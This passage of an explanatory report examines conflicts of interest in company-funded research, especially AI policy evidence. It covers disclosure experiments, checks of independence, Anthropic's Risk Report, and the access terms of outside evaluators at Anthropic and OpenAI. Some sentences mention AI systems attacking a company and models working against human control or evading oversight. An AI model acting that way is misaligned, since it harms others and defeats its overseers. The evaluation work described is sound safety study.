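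They also checked their estimates against citation patterns in economics, earlier medical studies and simulations with language models. The simulations are the weakest check, because a model trained on what people write may reflect what people say about conflicts of interest rather than how they behave.

*Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, a study of citations in medical journals, provides better evidence of how readers behave. Articles with disclosed conflicts got more citations than others, but this may be because companies work with better researchers. The study therefore looked at cases in which only the disclosure had changed. When a journal's new policy led an author to disclose a conflict, citations to that author's earlier article fell. Experts who recommended articles to family doctors were also less likely to choose those with disclosed conflicts. Specialists therefore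 seem to make some allowance for conflicts, even when no experimenter draws attention to them.

It is harder to tell whether readers correct by the right amount. A reader who discounted every conflicted paper by 39 percent would be wrong about many of them. For example, Anthropic's finding that programmers learned less when they used AI deserves no discount for bias in the product's favor, but a company report that supports the company's position on a pending bill may deserve a much larger discount.

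Even careful policymakers could have made no allowance for most of the ties in the social media papers, because the articles didn't mention them.

### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can also increase the bias in advice. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect their audience to discount what they say, and because they feel less guilty after giving fair warning.

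*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation, describes the experiment. In it, 147 students played a game that involved guessing the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely. Others were estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and received one adviser's written suggestion. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these, the estimator saw a note in large type disclosing this.

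| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. They were less accurate and earned about a fifth less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. Their average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because larger individual errors in both directions happened to cancel out.

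Most students underestimated the jars, so an estimator who sensibly distrusted high advice often moved away from the right answer. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people played a similar game with the sale prices of four houses near the university, which were easier to judge. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. This time, estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice significantly, which tended to help them, but the advice they received was worse.

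These experiments apply better to an adviser talking to a client than to a company publishing a report. The students were anonymous to each other and had no careers to protect, whereas a company economist signs a report that rivals and journalists will read. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harm in some later experiments. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Most biased experts believe what they are saying, and readers can't easily spot that kind of bias.

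A company can also exaggerate a forecast more easily than a count that outsiders can recalculate.

A smaller experiment in Cain's dissertation may be more relevant to reports that contain a memorable number. He and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States. Before answering, each student saw a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some also learned that the person supplying it was trying to push their answer up or down. The students' answers moved strongly toward the suggested figures, and the warnings made no significant difference. If lawmakers react the same way, a company's estimate of how many jobs are at risk could influence their own estimates even after they learn who produced it. A second estimate from someone with different interests might help them more than further disclosure about funding, though the experiment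 didn't test this.

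## How a regulator or reader can test independence

The experiments on doctors, economists and students suggest that a funding statement alone is a poor guide to how far to trust a company-funded paper. The six checks in the table work better, and are listed in the order a reader should try them.

| Check | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Who employs and funds the authors? | Acknowledgments and competing-interest statements; authors' CVs and company biographies; donor lists, charities' tax returns and grantmakers' databases |
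| Who chose the question, and who could have stopped publication? | The call for proposals and any published contract terms; otherwise, the authors |
| Are the data and method open? | Appendices, data and code repositories, and registries of study plans |
| What result would have hurt the sponsor, and could it have appeared? | The list of things the study measured, and what the sponsor tells customers and investors |
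| Does the policy request match the sponsor's lobbying? | House and Senate lobbying databases, the EU Transparency Register, letters to legislators, testimony and public comments |
| Has anyone with different interests found the same thing? | Later papers that cite the study, official statistics, and reports by rivals and critics |

Readers often have to look beyond a paper to find its funder. Casper and colleagues found five undisclosed ties in the article on evidence-based AI policy, all of which company biographies would have revealed. Regulators and readers can also look back further than the three years most disclosure rules cover, and ask who supplied data or computing power, because an author can depend on a company without taking its money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that technology journalists routinely ask scientists whether they have received industry funding or resources.

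Contracts are usually private, so the best way to find out who controlled a study may be to email its authors and ask whether the company could have stopped publication, and whether it had already seen the answer when it agreed to take part. Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry about this "first look" because a company can analyze its own data privately and then invite academics to study only the questions with answers it likes. The outside observer of a large project on the 2020 US election called its arrangement "independence by permission". The academic leaders chose their own team, but only from researchers who had worked with Meta before, and Meta had to approve every experiment.

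Registering a plan before a study makes it harder for researchers to change the method to get a more favorable result, but only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. One paper from the election project disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan, but a more important one came out only later. During the study, Meta had used 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced how much of it users saw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting a factory with air filters only while someone measures its pollution.

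Before reading a study's conclusion, a reader can write down what result the sponsor would not have wanted, then check whether the study could have produced it. Once the reader knows the conclusion, it is too easy to find a selfish motive for it. If no result the study could have produced would have bothered the sponsor, the study is closer to an advertisement than to research.

A company may lobby for a policy because its research supports it, so a match between a paper's policy request and the sponsor's lobbying is not evidence of bad faith. A mismatch can be more revealing, for example when a company's paper proposes a tax and its lobbyists support no tax bill. Letters and testimony are more useful for this check than quarterly lobbying reports, which seldom show which side a company took.

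Replication is most informative when the second team has its own data. Meta shared a dataset through a program called Social Science One, and several research teams published papers from it before anyone discovered that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Because those papers used the same data, they could have shared the error even if their findings agreed.

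Asking a chatbot to do all this is unwise. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that many policymakers and analysts already use commercial language models to interpret and even score AI bills, though the answers vary with the prompt and the model. Some of those models also come from companies that lobby on the bills. A chatbot may help find an author's past employers, as long as the reader confirms each one.

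### The checks on two documents

The report on open source AI that Meta commissioned from the Linux Foundation is a good test case for independence, because Meta opposes any review of models before release. Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block dangerous models, and in August 2026 it published a Risk Report on the dangers of its own models. One section covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to control.

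| Check | Report commissioned by Meta | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Employer and funder | Passes: it names Meta as sponsor | Passes: Anthropic published it as its own |
| Control | Fails on the question, since Meta commissioned the study; the contract would settle who could stop it | Fails: Anthropic chose the content and decided what to make public |
| Data and method | Mostly passes: readers can look up the studies it reviews | Mostly fails: important figures were only in a private version |
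| Unwelcome result | Mostly fails: a review of existing studies could hardly show that companies would manage well without open models | Fails in part: the private version contained a less comfortable sentence than the public one |
| Match with lobbying | Matches Meta's case against rules that would restrict open models | The subject matches, but the public wording made the danger look smaller |
| Replication | Weak: its most striking estimate is from one paper about ordinary software | Partial: an outside evaluator read the private version and objected to the public wording |

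In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also called an overall factor above two plausible. The outside evaluator, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

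Anthropic sells AI models and needs people to think it is developing them safely, and the public wording suited that interest better than it suited the company's lobbying position. A reader who knew only the lobbying position would have expected the opposite bias, because a company that wants strict rules gains from making AI progress look alarmingly fast. The gap is small, and 1.97 is less than two, but the public version mostly left out how unsure the company was.

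The two documents also show that independence and truth are separate questions. Meta did not pay for the software estimate its report cites, and the economists who produced it used open methods, but it is still a bad guide to what lawmakers need to know about AI models. Anthropic's figure failed most of the checks but was probably about right. The checks measure how much a reader has to take on trust, so when a paper fails them, that is a reason to look for other evidence, not to believe the opposite of what it says.

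### Outside evaluators and their contracts

METR could correct the public wording only because Anthropic had let it read the private version. Outside evaluators therefore solve only part of the problem of company control, and their independence depends heavily on their contracts.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started work under such an arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on November 16. Three of them, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, study how AI systems misbehave, and the fourth, Goodfire, is a company that analyzes the inner workings of models.

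| Evaluator and host | Money and other ties | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Raised commitments of about $71 million in six months; AI companies have given it access to models | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | As above | OpenAI picked one large training run; METR sets priorities within it | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
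| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Has done joint research with OpenAI; offers a monitoring product | Six staff for four months, on whether models work against human control | Two reports, on similar terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Offers a product for analyzing AI agents | Six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce publishes, on similar terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

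Anthropic's terms for METR have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, under terms that still let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is reassuring, but a reviewer who knows the company has a veto may write more cautiously. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the newer agreement. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR.

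Anthropic's power to redact mattered more than its lack of a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the October announcement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is sensible because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could cause the harm the assessment was about. But the redactions could also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers can't tell from the public text how often each motive applied.

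One clause limited the damage by giving METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they almost never do when a company publishes selectively. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

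OpenAI's terms are stricter about whom the assessors can talk to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

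NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The relationships may deepen, but the current terms fall well short of employee-like access.

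A narrow scope can weaken an assessment even if nothing is redacted. OpenAI let METR set its own priorities, but only within a training run that OpenAI had selected. Apollo has said that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, and this might prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo could then be free to publish everything it wanted and still be unable to answer those questions. Apollo is at least testing for results that OpenAI would dislike, such as a finding that training had rewarded models for evading control.

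Goodfire's work is the least like an independent assessment, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The arrangement could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a lawmaker shouldn't treat Goodfire's work as an outside opinion.

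METR has raised enough money that it doesn't need any one developer's fees, although a reader should still ask who its donors are and whether any of them own shares in a developer. Access is a bigger concern than money, because a company that can end METR's access has influence over it without paying anything. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client could not audit that client.

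Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the criticism applies more to METR's position than to its record. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says of Anthropic's February 2026 report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was therefore able to publish an unwelcome result, but one example can't show how it would behave if a finding threatened the whole relationship. METR also takes part in policy debates, through public comments and Senate testimony, and a law requiring outside assessments would probably give it more influence. Readers should compare its findings with its policy requests, as they would for a company.

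### Funding statements and the case for donor privacy

Congress and federal agencies could spare readers some of this work by requiring people who testify or submit comments to name whoever paid for the statement and for any attached study. A possible model is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 2013 request about silica research, but with answers required. The direct cost would be small, mostly staff time spent following up on incomplete forms.

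The best objection to forced disclosure is that it can expose people to retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, whose members had lost jobs and faced threats when others learned who they were. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that required charities to give the attorney general the names of their large donors, even though the state was supposed to keep those names confidential. An engineer at an AI company who gives money to a group that campaigns against her employer has an obvious reason to want privacy.

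Some people object to disclosure on free speech grounds even when nobody faces a threat. They argue that an anonymous comment should be judged on its reasoning, and that officials who see an unpopular funder's name may stop reading. In a study by Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors rated even rigorous trials lower when industry had paid for them, which suggests that the second worry is realistic. Still, the Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules for lobbyists and election advertising because the public has an interest in knowing who is trying to influence its government.

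A narrow rule would avoid much of the conflict. It could apply only to organizations that pay for a particular comment or study, leaving out individual donors and people who write for themselves. It could also exempt funders who show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals, as the courts already require for some small political parties. But a company could avoid the rule by giving a think tank general support instead of paying for a named study. To address this, the rule could also cover any organization that provides more than a tenth of a group's budget, as the EU register does for some groups. That would reach the funders of the most dependent groups, but not those of a think tank with many corporate donors who each give a smaller share.

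Small groups have a separate complaint, which is that a large developer has lawyers to fill in forms, while a charity with three employees may decide not to comment at all. Wagner's work on information capture suggests that the poorer side already drops out too often. Casper and colleagues answer the general complaint about burden by distinguishing rules about process, such as reporting requirements, from rules about what companies may build. They think process rules are usually much less burdensome, and point out that leading developers have already promised to do many of the things on their list. This is a fair answer for OpenAI or Google, but it doesn't help the charity. It would probably help to require only a one-paragraph statement covering ties above a minimum amount, such as the $10,000 that economics journals use for some ties.

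### Changing who produces the evidence

Funding statements don't reveal unpublished studies. To help with this, governments could require companies to register certain studies before they know the results, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. With a complete register, lawmakers could see whether a company that had published nothing on a subject had ever studied it. If a company had listed ten studies of how its chatbot affects teenagers and published one, a legislative aide could ask about the other nine.

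AI companies analyze usage data constantly, so it would be hard to say when a routine query becomes a study. A company could also explore the data privately and register only the questions that turned out well. The most serious objection is that companies might stop looking for harm. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that already warns businesses about keeping written records of danger, because a plaintiff may find them. They propose requiring companies to assess and document certain risks, so that companies could not avoid looking for them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest a milder rule that would make companies disclose which experiments they ran, though not necessarily the results. This would reveal fewer trade secrets and still let outsiders know which experiments to ask about.

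Giving outside researchers access to company data would reduce the need to trust company studies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to share some data with researchers, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues think it is too early to know how well this will work. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, especially with chatbots, because people tell them about medical and family problems. Researchers could work in secure rooms and take no data out, as they do with confidential US census records, and a board without ties to the company could decide who gets access.

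A company would still be supplying the data, and outsiders can't easily check that it is complete. Researchers waited almost two years for the Social Science One data, which was missing users. In a newer project on teenagers' well-being, Meta is sharing data with four laboratories, but they can't ask for data on which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers reportedly found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The four laboratories could not find that pattern, however honest they were.

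Independent work also needs money. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while federal grants to study misinformation totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. The comparison exaggerates a real gap, because most of Meta's spending goes on building products. Wei and colleagues also recommend funding that doesn't depend on industry.

Public funding would cost taxpayers money, and governments have interests too. An administration that wants fast AI development, or owns a stake in a developer, could cut funding for research it dislikes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that recent US funding decisions have already reduced or ended some research on social media and misinformation. Public grants can also favor scientists who built their careers on company money and data. Spreading the funding across several agencies and countries would help. So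 would an international panel that regularly reviewed the evidence, like the one on climate change, though it would be slow for a subject that changes every few months.

Finally, Wei and colleagues want governments to employ more people who understand the technology. Officials with their own experts would be harder to defeat in the "technical weeds" and could rerun a company's analysis instead of relying on its summary. But AI companies can pay good engineers far more than an agency can. Many of the best candidates will also have worked for those companies or hope to, which creates a conflict of interest. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce that conflict but put off some applicants.

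In-house staff could also check redacted evidence. Casper and colleagues propose that companies publish redacted versions of their safety documents and give the authorities the full ones. A government engineer could then read the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment and tell legislators whether it supports the conclusion, without publishing anything a competitor could use.
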